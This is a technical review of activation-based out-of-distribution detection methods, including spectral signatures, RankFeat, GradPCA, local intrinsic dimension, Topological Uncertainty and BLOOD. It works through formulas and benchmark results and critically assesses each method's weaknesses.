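*Improving Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (Karimi and Gholipour, 2020) uses the whole spectrum instead of one summary number. Its networks do segmentation, marking the part of a three-dimensional scan that belongs to an organ. A network trained on livers will confidently mark something in a brain scan too. Computing distances between full feature maps is impractical because the maps are huge and there may be only a few dozen training scans. The spectrum of the network's last feature map has only 14 values, one per channel.

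1. Reshape the last feature map into a matrix and compute its singular values.
2. Take their logarithms and scale the resulting vector to length one. This is the scan's spectral signature, $\sigma(x)$.
3. Score the scan by the distance to the nearest training signature,
$$s_{\text{sig}}(x) = \min_j \lVert \sigma(x) - \sigma(x_j) \rVert.$$
4. Flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, compute the same distance for each training scan against all the others, and take the mean plus 2.5 standard deviations.

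A higher score means a more unfamiliar scan. The score goes up if the spectrum is flatter or steeper than usual, so nobody has to decide in advance whether OOD scans have simpler or more complex features.

The logarithm and the scaling are meant to remove the effect of image intensity, but they remove only part of it. Doubling every activation adds the same constant to each logarithm, and scaling the vector to length one does not remove that constant. This may matter little in Karimi and Gholipour's experiments, because they standardise the scans beforehand, but it could matter with a scanner whose intensities they had not seen.

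In the first experiment, a network trained on eight datasets of fetal brains, prostates, hearts and livers was tested on pancreases, spleens and hippocampi. The signature reached an AUROC of 100%. A common alternative, which runs the network ten times with random units switched off and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is, reached 62%. In the second experiment, a network trained on newborn brains was tested on fetal brains, and the signature again separated the two groups perfectly. Scores were higher for the younger fetuses, whose brains look least like a newborn's.

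The third experiment used three kinds of liver MRI that are hard to tell apart by eye. A network trained on two of them failed on the third, with an overlap of about 0.40 between its outline and the correct one (1 is perfect). The signature flagged the scans from the third kind. When the network was trained on a different pair, its overlap on the remaining kind was 0.89, and most of those scans stayed below the threshold. The score thus tracked whether the network outlined the scans accurately, which is more useful to a hospital than whether the scans came from a new source.

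These results come from small test sets. The liver datasets have 20 scans each, which leaves about a dozen ID scans for testing. The OOD scans came from separate datasets, each with its own organ, age group or scanner setting, so perfect separation between datasets is weak evidence that the scores would flag a single unusual patient.

### RankFeat and the largest singular value

In *RankFeat*, Song, Sebe and Wang (2022) found that the largest singular value of an ImageNet classifier's features tends to be much larger for OOD images than for in-distribution images, while the other singular values are about the same. This implies a lower effective rank for OOD images. For example, hypothetical singular values of 10, 3, 3 and 3 give an effective rank of 2.1, and raising the first to 20 lowers it to 1.4. Researchers disagree about whether OOD features are simpler in general.

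Song and colleagues noticed that deleting the largest component changed the predicted class for most OOD images but few ID images. They built their method on this observation and did not use the singular value itself as the score.

1. Run the network as far as one of its later layers and reshape the feature map into $X$.
2. Subtract the largest component: $X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^\top$.
3. Send $X'$ through the remaining layers to get new logits $z'_c$.
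4. Use the energy of these logits as the OOD score, so that a higher value means a more unfamiliar input.

Step 2 needs only the largest singular value, which power iteration can estimate without a full SVD. This method repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles on the leading direction. Twenty rounds gave practically the same results as the full SVD and cut the time per image from 18 to 9 milliseconds.

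The classifier was a ResNet with four blocks of layers. Averaging the logits from removals after Block 3 and Block 4 gave an AUROC of 92.2% over four OOD datasets and missed 36.8% of OOD images. The plain energy score had an AUROC of 82.7% and missed 71.0%. Early layers were much less useful. Removal after Block 1 missed 76.7%, worse than no removal.

Song and colleagues also varied how much of the Block 4 feature map they removed. The values are percentages averaged over the same four datasets.

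| What the network keeps | AUROC | Missed OOD images (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (energy score) | 82.7 | 71.0 |
| All but the largest component | 87.8 | 39.7 |
| All but the two largest | 87.5 | 57.9 |
| All but the three largest | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| Only the largest component | 86.3 | 58.5 |

The last row does not fit well with their explanation that the largest component causes the network's overconfidence on OOD images. The energy of that component alone detects OOD images better than the energy of the full map, but if their explanation were right, using that component alone should make OOD images look familiar.

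Their mathematical argument is also incomplete. For the last feature map they derive an upper limit on the energy with its sign reversed,

$$\log \sum_c e^{z'_c} < \frac{1}{HW}\Big(\sum_i s_i - s_1\Big) \lVert M \rVert_\infty + \lVert b \rVert_\infty + \log Q,$$

where $M$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the final layer and $Q$ is the number of classes. Subtracting a larger $s_1$ lowers the limit by more, so it falls further for OOD images. What remains in the bracket is the sum of the other singular values, however, and by their own measurements those hardly differ between ID and OOD. The formula can explain why OOD scores move more than ID scores, but not why the two end up apart. Song and colleagues themselves offer it as an aid to understanding and not as a guarantee.

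A comparison with random matrices is more informative. Theory predicts the spectrum of a matrix of pure noise. Before the removal, ID and OOD feature maps were about equally far from that spectrum, with divergences of 18.4 and 18.2. After the removal, the divergences were 17.1 for ID and 15.8 for OOD. The rest of an OOD feature map therefore looks more like noise than the rest of an ID map, and probably carries less evidence for any class.

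RankFeat did much worse in later benchmarks. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an unrelated method with a similar name, lists results for 34 earlier detectors on ResNet-18, a smaller network. The table below shows the original ImageNet result in the top row and the results from *RankOOD* beneath it, all in percent. MSP is the maximum softmax probability.

| Training data | OOD images | RankFeat, AUROC | MSP, AUROC | RankFeat, missed | MSP, missed |
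|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Four datasets | 92.2 | 79.3 | 36.8 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 79.5 | 88.0 | 60.9 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 75.9 | 90.7 | 57.4 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 61.9 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 67.1 | 77.8 | 69.5 | 58.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 56.9 | 83.3 | 92.1 | 54.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 38.2 | 90.1 | 97.7 | 35.4 |

With CIFAR-100 as the training data, RankFeat missed 80.59% of near-OOD images, compared with 54.80% for the softmax baseline. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, RankFeat ranked far-OOD images as more familiar than ID images more often than not. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because RankFeat still ranked near-OOD images as less familiar than ID images slightly more often than not.

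Harder OOD images cannot explain all of this, because two of the three far-OOD datasets for ImageNet-200, iNaturalist and Textures, were also in the original evaluation, where RankFeat had an AUROC of about 92% on each. The number of classes doesn't fully explain it either. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists RankFeat at 51% on near OOD and 54% on far OOD for a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet. The large first singular value is probably a property of particular networks, so anyone who wants to use RankFeat should first check whether their network has it.

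Researchers later applied the idea to the network's weights. *RankFeat&RankWeight* (Song, Wang and Sebe, 2023) also removes the largest component from a weight matrix. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) averages several saved versions of a network and lets training adjust the leading weight components in the process. This improved detection with softmax confidence, but results with the Mahalanobis distance were mixed.

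### When a new direction proves that an input is OOD

A spectrum can also describe the training set as a whole. If the training activations fill only some of the available directions, an input that activates a new one must be unfamiliar. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, turned this into a theorem. Let $h(x)$ be any vector of features computed from an input, such as the activations of one layer, and let

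$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,h(X)^\top\big]$$

be its average over the training distribution. The range of $S$ is the subspace that the training features fill. Write $P h(x)$ for the part of $h(x)$ inside it. If $\lVert P h(x) \rVert < \lVert h(x) \rVert$ and $h$ is continuous at $x$, then $x$ is OOD, in the strict sense that the training distribution gives it no density.

Let $w$ be a direction orthogonal to the subspace. Then $w^\top S w$, the average squared component of the training features along $w$, is zero, so the features of a training input have no component along $w$, with probability one. If the features of $x$ do have such a component, then so do the features of all inputs close enough to $x$, because features vary continuously with the input. These nearby inputs together have probability zero under the training distribution, so $x$ lies outside its support.

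Suppose all training features have the form $(a, b, 0)$. An input with features $(3, 0, 4)$ has only $9/25 = 36\%$ of its squared length inside the subspace, so the theorem applies, and the component outside the subspace proves that the input is OOD. An input with features $(300, 400, 0)$ lies entirely inside the subspace, so the theorem can't show whether it is OOD, even if no training input ever came near those values. The same is true of the airplane shown to the cat-dog classifier if its activations happen to be a mixture of those for cats and dogs.

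In the worst case, the training features fill every direction, so no input can have a component outside their span and the test detects nothing. This normally happens with logits, because training pushes the logits of different classes in different directions until they fill the whole space. The penultimate layer is more promising because neural collapse confines its activations to roughly one direction per class. Seleznova and colleagues note that this structure weakens in earlier layers, and that an attacker can craft inputs whose activations imitate those of in-distribution inputs.

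There is also the problem of estimating $S$ from a finite sample. If the estimate is off by at most $\epsilon$, the true $S$ has rank $C$, and its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is $\lambda_C$, then an input is certainly OOD when the share of its squared length inside the estimated subspace is below

$$1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_C - \epsilon}.$$

With $\lambda_C = 1$, the limit is 0.78 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ but only 0.14 at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Once $\epsilon$ reaches a third of $\lambda_C$, the formula can no longer certify any input. Real features also tend to vary a little in every direction, so detectors usually keep the main directions and drop the rest. ID inputs then have small components outside the subspace too, so the threshold produces false flags, as ordinary thresholds do.

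*GradPCA* itself applies the idea to gradients, which measure how the network's output responds to a small change in each weight. Gradients of ID inputs lie close to a subspace with about one dimension per class, while the full space has one dimension per weight. This should make gradients of OOD inputs less likely to fall near the subspace by chance. On a CIFAR-100 classifier pretrained on a larger image dataset, the method had an average AUROC of 94.0%. A related method that uses activations did slightly better, at 95.4%, so the theoretical advantage of gradients did not appear in this test.

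The same experiments help explain RankFeat's uneven record because they also tested ReAct, a detector that caps unusually strong activations. Song and colleagues had argued that ReAct works by limiting the influence of the same large singular value that RankFeat removes. ReAct's AUROC was 81% on the pretrained CIFAR-100 classifier but only 21% on another with matched accuracy that was trained from scratch. Scores based on distance to the training activations also did worse on the second network, but by much less. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, for example, fell from 91% to 84%.

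### Local intrinsic dimension

LID comes from the way volume grows with radius. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by $2^2 = 4$, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^3 = 8$. One can therefore work backwards from the growth to the dimension. For activations, the number of training inputs within a given distance takes the place of volume. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances from the input to its $k$ nearest training inputs, in increasing order, the estimate is

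$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose the four nearest distances are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Their logarithms are −0.69, −0.36, −0.11 and 0, the mean is −0.29, and the estimate is about 3.5. Distances of 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0 give about 23. The second set has no close neighbours and several at nearly the same distance, which is typical of high-dimensional space. Some authors divide by $k-1$ instead of $k$, which gives 2.6 and 17 here. The difference is small with the 20 or more neighbours that detectors use.

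Multiplying all the neighbour distances by ten leaves LID unchanged, so LID does not simply measure distance. But it can still rise when an input is farther from its neighbours. Adding 10 to each of the distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 raises the estimate from 3.5 to 48, because the four neighbours are now almost equally far away. A high LID can mean either that the input sits in a high-dimensional region or that it is far from a compact group of training inputs.

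Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used LID to detect adversarial images. They expected adversarial images to have high LID because ordinary images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and an attack that can alter any pixel will usually push an image off that surface. In one illustration, an adversarial point had an LID of 4.36 and a normal point had an LID of 1.53, although both had the same number of neighbours, the same mean distance to them and the same estimated density.

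Their detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer, using the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images, and feeds the values to a logistic regression. The regression learns to separate adversarial examples from normal and randomly noisy images, so the detector needs examples of an attack for training. On CIFAR-10, AUROC ranged from 82% for the simplest attack to 99.8%, with 98.9% for the strongest attack at the time. A regression trained on only the simplest attack still reached between 82% and 93% on the others.

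Random noise of the same size left LID almost unchanged in these experiments. LID differed between adversarial and normal images only in the last layers of the CIFAR-10 network, most clearly at the softmax output.

Ma and colleagues then attacked their own detector by adding LID to the quantity the attack minimises, and at least 95.7% of the attempts failed. In the same year, however, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found the detector unreliable against inputs designed to evade it.

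### LID layer by layer in speech models

A study of speech shows better how LID responds to ordinary disturbances. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) examined WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, two models trained on unlabelled recordings and used as the basis for speech recognition. They took 918 short recordings of people reading aloud and added white noise, crowd babble, a second speaker, or one of two adversarial signals. They set the volume of each disturbance relative to the speech and estimated LID at all 12 layers.

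The table shows the average rise in LID over clean speech at the loudest setting, where a disturbance can be as strong as the speech. The last column gives the rise in WavLM's word error rate, in percentage points.

| Disturbance | LID rise, WavLM | LID rise, wav2vec 2.0 | Error rise, WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the last layer's activations | 16.0 | 10.1 | 94 |
| Attack on the transcript | 10.5 | 6.2 | 84 |
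| Second speaker | 4.6 | 5.8 | 100 |
| Babble | 3.5 | 7.5 | 72 |
| White noise | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4 |

Every disturbance raised LID, so a high value does not identify an attack. In wav2vec 2.0, babble raised it more than the attack on the transcript did. LID also matched the damage to the transcript only roughly. A second speaker ruined the transcript completely but raised LID fairly modestly. The figures for white noise may be low partly because the researchers capped its volume and did not always raise it to the nominal level.

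As the disturbances got quieter, they changed LID less, and the attacks became harder to tell from ordinary noise. LID under ordinary noise returned towards its value for clean speech, while the attacks more often left it raised in the early layers. Ma and colleagues found the opposite in their image classifier, where the last layers were the useful ones.

Two choices in the method complicate the comparison with clean speech. For each condition, the team picked the number of neighbours $k$ partly by how large a rise in LID it produced, which favours large rises. The order of the disturbances was still broadly similar with $k$ fixed at 50 or 100. The team also looked for each sound's neighbours among recordings with the same disturbance, whereas Ma and colleagues used normal images. A system that receives a single disturbed recording would have no others with that disturbance to compare it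 with.

A logistic regression on the 12 LID values distinguished attacks from ordinary noise at the same volume with AUROCs between 78% and 100%. The test did not include clean speech. In the hardest case, the quietest attack on wav2vec 2.0's last layer, catching 95% of the attacks also falsely flagged 69% of the recordings with ordinary noise. Attacks that quiet almost never spoiled the transcript, so missing them would do little harm, but a reviewer would still have to check the false flags.

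### Unfamiliar inputs that gather at one point

LID describes the surroundings of one input at a time. Huang, Li and colleagues looked in 2020 at where OOD inputs lie as a group. In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* they reported that the activations of OOD inputs tend to gather near a single point, which they called the feature space singularity. They estimate this point, $\phi^*$, by averaging the activations for random noise images. The score is then the distance to it with the sign reversed,

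$$s_{\text{FSS}}(x) = -\lVert \phi(x) - \phi^* \rVert,$$

so that inputs closer to the point count as more unfamiliar.

Unlike the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, this score would not flag an input whose activations are far from both the training activations and $\phi^*$. It therefore depends on the inputs it should flag gathering near $\phi^*$ in the network being used.

The observation also shows why the same OOD inputs can be described as both "simple" and "complex". Inputs crowded around one point vary little as a group. Yet each can have a high LID, because the detector measures its distances to training inputs, many of which may be about equally far from that point.

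## Scores from the activation graph and from changes between layers

Effective rank and local intrinsic dimension (LID) describe the activations of a single layer, while other scores describe the step from one layer to the next. Topological Uncertainty uses the activation graph, made up of the connections between two layers, each weighted by how strongly a given input drives it. BLOOD measures how sharply a layer's output changes when the activations entering it change slightly. A higher value of either score is supposed to mean a less familiar input.

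### Topological Uncertainty step by step

Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, compute their score as follows.

1. Run the input through the network. For each pair of neighbouring layers, give the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ the strength $|W(i,j)\,x(i)|$, where $x(i)$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $W(i,j)$ is the network's own weight on that connection.
2. Find the maximum spanning tree. This is the set of connections that links all the units without forming a loop and has the largest total strength.
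3. Sort the strengths in the tree from largest to smallest. Write $D_l(x) = (w_1, \dots, w_N)$ for the sorted list at layer $l$.
4. Take the average list $\overline{D}_{l,k}$ of the training inputs to which the network gave the same predicted class $k$, and compute the distance
$$\text{Dist}\big(D_l(x), \overline{D}_{l,k}\big) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_i - \overline{w}_i)^2}.$$
5. Average the distances over the $L$ layers:
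$$s_{\text{TU}}(x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{Dist}\big(D_l(x), \overline{D}_{l,k}\big).$$

Suppose two units with activations 2 and 1 feed two units in the next layer. The first unit's connections have weights 1.5 and −1, and the second unit's have weights 1 and 0.5, so the four strengths are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. We build the tree by adding connections from the strongest down and skipping any that would close a loop. The first three connections link all four units and the last would close a loop, so the tree's strengths are (3, 2, 1). If the training average for the predicted class is (3, 2.5, 0.5), the differences are 0, −0.5 and 0.5, and the distance is $\sqrt{0.5/3} \approx 0.41$.

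The word "topological" refers to how separate groups of units join as connections are added. Each connection strength in the tree marks the point at which two groups merge, and topologists call the list of these points a persistence diagram. Between a layer of 784 units and one of 512, the tree keeps only 1,295 of the graph's 401,408 connections.

Sorting the strengths discards which units they connect, so an input could produce the same strengths on completely different connections and get a distance of zero. Unlike effective rank, the score also depends on how strongly the network responds overall. In the example, doubling both activations turns the tree into (6, 4, 2) and raises the distance from 0.41 to 2.12, although the pattern of connections is the same.

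*Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the tree always includes every unit's strongest connection. In the example, these connections are 3, 2 and 1, which make up the whole tree. Topological Uncertainty therefore largely compares the strength of each unit's strongest connection with its usual strength for that class.

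Girrbach and colleagues studied neural persistence, an older measure that builds the same kind of tree from the network's weights alone. They trained small classifiers of digits, letters and clothing. In the later layers of the deep classifiers, they found no meaningful pattern in where the large weights were, so neural persistence measured little more than the variance of the weights. This does not necessarily apply to Topological Uncertainty, because activation graphs vary from input to input.

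Their other objection, that averaging over layers ignores how the layers work together, does apply to it. They propose linking each input unit directly to each output unit, and giving the link the strength of the weakest connection on the strongest path between them. They report that a score built this way detects image corruptions better than Topological Uncertainty.

### Results against a weak baseline

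Lacombe and colleagues got their best results on molecules. They trained small networks with one hidden layer of 32 units on two chemical datasets, MUTAG and COX2. The OOD inputs were molecules from the other dataset and random graphs with about as many atoms and bonds as the real ones. AUROC was at least 99.8% in all four tests, and the method missed no OOD inputs at the usual threshold. Softmax confidence had an AUROC between 1% and 31%.

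In three of the four tests, confidence ranked the two groups almost perfectly backwards, so flagging the molecules with the *highest* confidence would have given an AUROC above 98%. Nobody would have known to do that in advance, but it shows that the networks' outputs already contained most of the information needed to tell the two groups apart.

The results on images are weaker. The table gives them in percent for a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

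| OOD images | Confidence, AUROC | Topological Uncertainty, AUROC | Confidence, missed | Topological Uncertainty, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 25.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 54.9 | 86.4 | 93.6 | 65.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 27.6 | 65.8 | 90.6 | 83.6 |
| DTD (textures) | 32.6 | 57.3 | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| Uniform noise | 31.8 | 80.2 | 91.5 | 59.1 |
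| Gaussian noise | 27.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 18.8 |

Topological Uncertainty beats confidence in every row, but confidence does unusually badly here. Zhang and colleagues, using a different CIFAR-10 network, measured an average AUROC of 90.7% for confidence on far-OOD images. Reversing the confidence score would have given AUROCs of 72% on house numbers and 67% on textures, both higher than Topological Uncertainty's. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that their method performs poorly on textures, where it misses nine images in ten.

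The ID scores also appear to come from the same training inputs that were used to compute the class averages. New ID inputs would probably lie somewhat farther from those averages, and some would produce false flags.

Another comparison, which uses a network trained on MNIST and clothing images as the OOD data, contains an error. It lists an AUROC of 64% for the confidence baseline and no missed OOD images. If a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images catches every OOD image, each OOD image scores above at least 95% of the ID images, so the AUROC must be at least 95%.

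### Other uses of activation graphs

Lacombe and colleagues also used Topological Uncertainty to watch for gradual changes in the data. They took 1,000 test digits and inverted more and more pixels at random, up to 500 of the 784 in each image. Accuracy fell and the score rose, while the network's confidence stayed close to 100%. When they blurred the digits instead, confidence fell along with accuracy, so the score was less necessary. They suggest checking each day's distribution of scores for sudden changes, but add that the link between the score and accuracy is not guaranteed.

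The score can also help in choosing among existing networks for unlabeled data. Lacombe and colleagues trained 45 networks, each to tell two digits apart, and gave all of them images of an unknown pair. The five networks with the lowest average Topological Uncertainty were 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. Choosing by confidence gave a difference of 6.6 points, and a perfect method would have given about 50.

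Their implementation was slow. For a layer with 784 inputs and 512 outputs, loading the connections into the topology software took up to 0.9 seconds, and finding the tree then took about 0.03 seconds on a laptop processor. They expected better software to shorten the loading time.

Fukushima and Kamata (2025), in *Topological Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection in the Neural-network EoS Inference*, applied the method to their network, which takes the masses and radii of about 15 to 20 neutron stars and infers how pressure depends on density inside such stars. They wanted to detect when the network's answer was wrong without knowing the right answer.

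1. Run the network on simulated stars, for which the correct answer is known.
2. Sort the cases into successes and failures, according to whether the largest error in the logarithm of the pressure stays within a tolerance.
3. Compute the average tree strengths for each group.
4. For new data, compute the Topological Uncertainty against both averages, and predict a failure if the failure average is closer.

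The method detected more than 90% of failures in the best case, but the rate depended on the design of the network. Unlike the original method, this one requires examples of failures and is meant to detect wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. Fukushima and Kamata average the absolute differences between tree strengths instead of squaring them, so the distance in the worked example would be 0.33 rather than 0.41.

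*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, describes how Goibert and colleagues used activation graphs to detect adversarial inputs. They suspected that attacks change the output by sending signals through connections that ordinary inputs hardly use. Adversarial inputs produced persistence diagrams with more points on average, which suggests more complex graphs. A support vector machine trained on the diagrams detected several kinds of attack on several image datasets. Lacombe and colleagues' version cannot use the number of points, because the sizes of the two layers fix how many strengths the tree contains.

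### A Bayesian version that tests whole sets of inputs

*Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yeh and Yang, 2025) adapted the idea to Bayesian neural networks. Training such a network produces a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed set, and each draw from the distribution gives a slightly different network. The paper's measure, predictive topological uncertainty (pTU), is the variance of the tree strengths across several of these networks.

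With $D_l^{(i)}(x)$ for the sorted strengths at layer $l$ in the $i$-th of $m$ sampled networks, and $\overline{D}_l(x)$ for their average over the $m$ networks,

$$\text{pTU}(x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Dist}\big(D_l^{(i)}(x), \overline{D}_l(x)\big)^2.$$

Suppose two sampled networks give the trees (3, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 0) for the same input at one layer. Their average is (3, 2.5, 0.5). Each tree is at a squared distance of $0.5/3 \approx 0.17$ from this average, so the layer contributes a variance of 0.17. This calculation averages over different networks for one input, whereas the original method averages over different training inputs for one network. A high pTU therefore means that the sampled networks respond differently to the input, but it does not directly measure how far the input is from the training data.

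Yeh and Yang prove that the measure is stable. Let $X$ and $X'$ be random inputs from two sources. Then

$$W_p\big(\text{pTU}(X), \text{pTU}(X')\big) \le C \, W_p(X, X'),$$

where $W_p$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, and $C$ is a constant. The theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded, that the distribution over weights is roughly normal, and that the activation function never enlarges differences, which is true of ReLU.

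The theorem limits how much a small change in the inputs can change the distribution of pTU. Two very different sets of inputs may still have the same distribution, so the theorem does not guarantee that the method will detect a shift. The limit may also be loose, because $C$ includes products of constants from successive layers and can be very large in a deep network.

To test for a shift, Yeh and Yang compare two sets of inputs of equal size.

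1. Compute pTU for every input in both sets.
2. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of values. With equal numbers, this only requires sorting both and comparing them entry by entry.
3. Pool the values, shuffle them, split them into two new sets and measure the distance again. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original one. If it is below 0.05, conclude that the sets come from different sources.

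The test gives one result for a whole set of inputs. A hospital could use it to detect that this month's scans differ from last month's, but not to pick out the unusual scans for a reviewer. Although pTU gives each input a number, Yeh and Yang do not use it to flag single inputs.

They tested three small networks and converted all images to greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels. The table gives the p-values, and a value below 0.05 counts as a detected shift.

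| Training data | House numbers | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.976 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.001 | 0.946 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.001 |

The test detected every change of dataset. Yeh and Yang write that it failed to recognise CIFAR-10 as OOD for the house-number network, and they attribute this to the network's low accuracy of 70%. But the p-value they list, 0.026, is below their threshold. The comparison of clothing with clothing is more worrying because its p-value of 0.053 is only just above the threshold, so the test nearly raised a false alarm, though a single low value can occur by chance.

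These datasets look nothing alike, so the test should easily tell them apart. In another experiment, Yeh and Yang added noise to the clothing images and gradually raised the noise's average brightness. Across 100 repetitions at each level, the test detected the shift more often as the brightness rose. Training the network on mildly noisy images made the test less sensitive to such noise, which they interpret as a sign of a more robust network.

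When they trained seven networks with two to eight layers, pTU values spread out more as the networks got deeper, although they describe pTU as insensitive to the network's architecture. Values from one network are therefore not a safe reference for another.

The 2025 paper *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* also uses a set of inputs, but not connections. It treats the hidden activations of many inputs as a cloud of points and measures how long features such as separate clusters or loops persist as the points are joined over increasing distances. Training and test images form simple clouds in a well-trained network, and the average persistence differs for OOD images. This difference may be hard to use for detection, however. Even OOD images from CIFAR-100 had few persistent loops, and the paper concludes that average and maximum persistence may not be the best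 summaries.

### BLOOD and the smoothness of the next step

*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) presents BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution detection), a method for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. BLOOD is based on how a layer transforms activations close to those of the input. Jelenić and colleagues expected training to make the transformation between layers smooth around familiar inputs and leave it rougher elsewhere.

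The Jacobian matrix $J_l$ describes this step. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ of the next layer changes when activation $j$ of layer $l$ changes slightly. BLOOD adds up the squares of all the entries:

$$\phi_l(x) = \lVert J_l \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} \left( \frac{\partial (a_{l+1})_i}{\partial (a_l)_j} \right)^2.$$

A large sum means that a small change in the activations produces a large change at the next layer. For example,

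$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives $\phi = 4 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 9$.

Computing the whole matrix takes a separate pass for each activation in the layer, or 768 passes in the language models that Jelenić and colleagues tested. To estimate the sum instead, they draw two random vectors $v$ and $w$, with independent entries of mean zero and variance one, and compute $(w^\top J v)^2$. This measures how much the output moves in direction $w$ when the activations move in direction $v$. Its average over all possible draws is exactly $\phi$.

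We can check this on the matrix above by letting every entry of $v$ and $w$ be 1 or −1. Squaring removes the overall sign, so we only need to consider $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ for each vector. The four combinations give 25, 1, 9 and 1, which average 9.

BLOOD draws the entries from a normal distribution and averages over 50 pairs of vectors. The estimate for a single input is still noisy, with a standard error between 20% and 40% of the true value, depending on how evenly the matrix spreads its effect over different directions. This makes flagging somewhat random for inputs near the threshold.

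One version of the score averages $\phi_l$ over all layers, and the other uses only the last step. Neither needs the training data, so both suit models that somebody else trained on private data. Setting a threshold still requires some ID inputs.

In their main tests, Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on eight text-classification tasks. The OOD inputs were sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large general collection. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five training runs, for the last-step version of BLOOD, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the Mahalanobis distance.

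| Task | RoBERTa: BLOOD | MSP | Mahalanobis | ELECTRA: BLOOD | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 72.8 | 71.7 | 85.4 | 78.1 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Subjective or objective | 74.7 | 74.6 | 93.5 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 81.6 |
| News topics | 62.0 | 73.6 | 82.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 86.1 |
| Question types | 95.3 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| Patents | 89.5 | 70.2 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 78.6 | 98.3 |
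| Amazon product types | 93.2 | 89.1 | 98.4 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 95.5 |
| Film genres | 85.2 | 75.0 | 95.1 | 90.6 | 73.8 | 93.0 |
| Newsgroup topics | 72.0 | 77.5 | 90.7 | 82.5 | 76.5 | 89.1 |

BLOOD beats the softmax baseline in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and by a wide margin on patents and film genres. The Mahalanobis distance, an older score that requires the training data, beats BLOOD in 15 of the 16. BLOOD is therefore mainly useful to people who don't have that data.

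The share of OOD inputs missed varies widely between tasks. When ELECTRA was trained on patents, BLOOD missed 15% of OOD texts at the usual threshold, while the softmax baseline missed 77%. When ELECTRA was trained on film review sentiment, BLOOD missed 78%.

It is also hard to know in advance which layers to use. The last step usually worked better than the average over all layers, but on newsgroup topics with RoBERTa the average had an AUROC of 84%, compared with 72% for the last step. On film review sentiment, the average was no better than guessing. Jelenić and colleagues found that they could usually improve the score by learning how much weight to give each layer, but this required examples of OOD inputs.

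### Why training changes the smoothness

Jelenić and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the activations of each text to find out where the difference in smoothness comes from. The upper layers changed most, which fits the good results of the last-step version. In ELECTRA, the activations of ID texts usually moved farther than those of OOD texts. Averaged over layers, this happened in 77% to 84% of random pairs on six of the eight tasks, and in a higher share on the other two. This supports the idea that training smooths the region around familiar inputs and leaves the rest roughly as it was.

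RoBERTa behaved differently on the four tasks with the most classes. On film genres, for example, a random ID text had moved farther than a random OOD text only 34% of the time, averaged over layers. Jelenić and colleagues think that a difficult task changes the whole network more, making the step between layers smoother for ID texts and sharper for OOD texts, both of which would help BLOOD.

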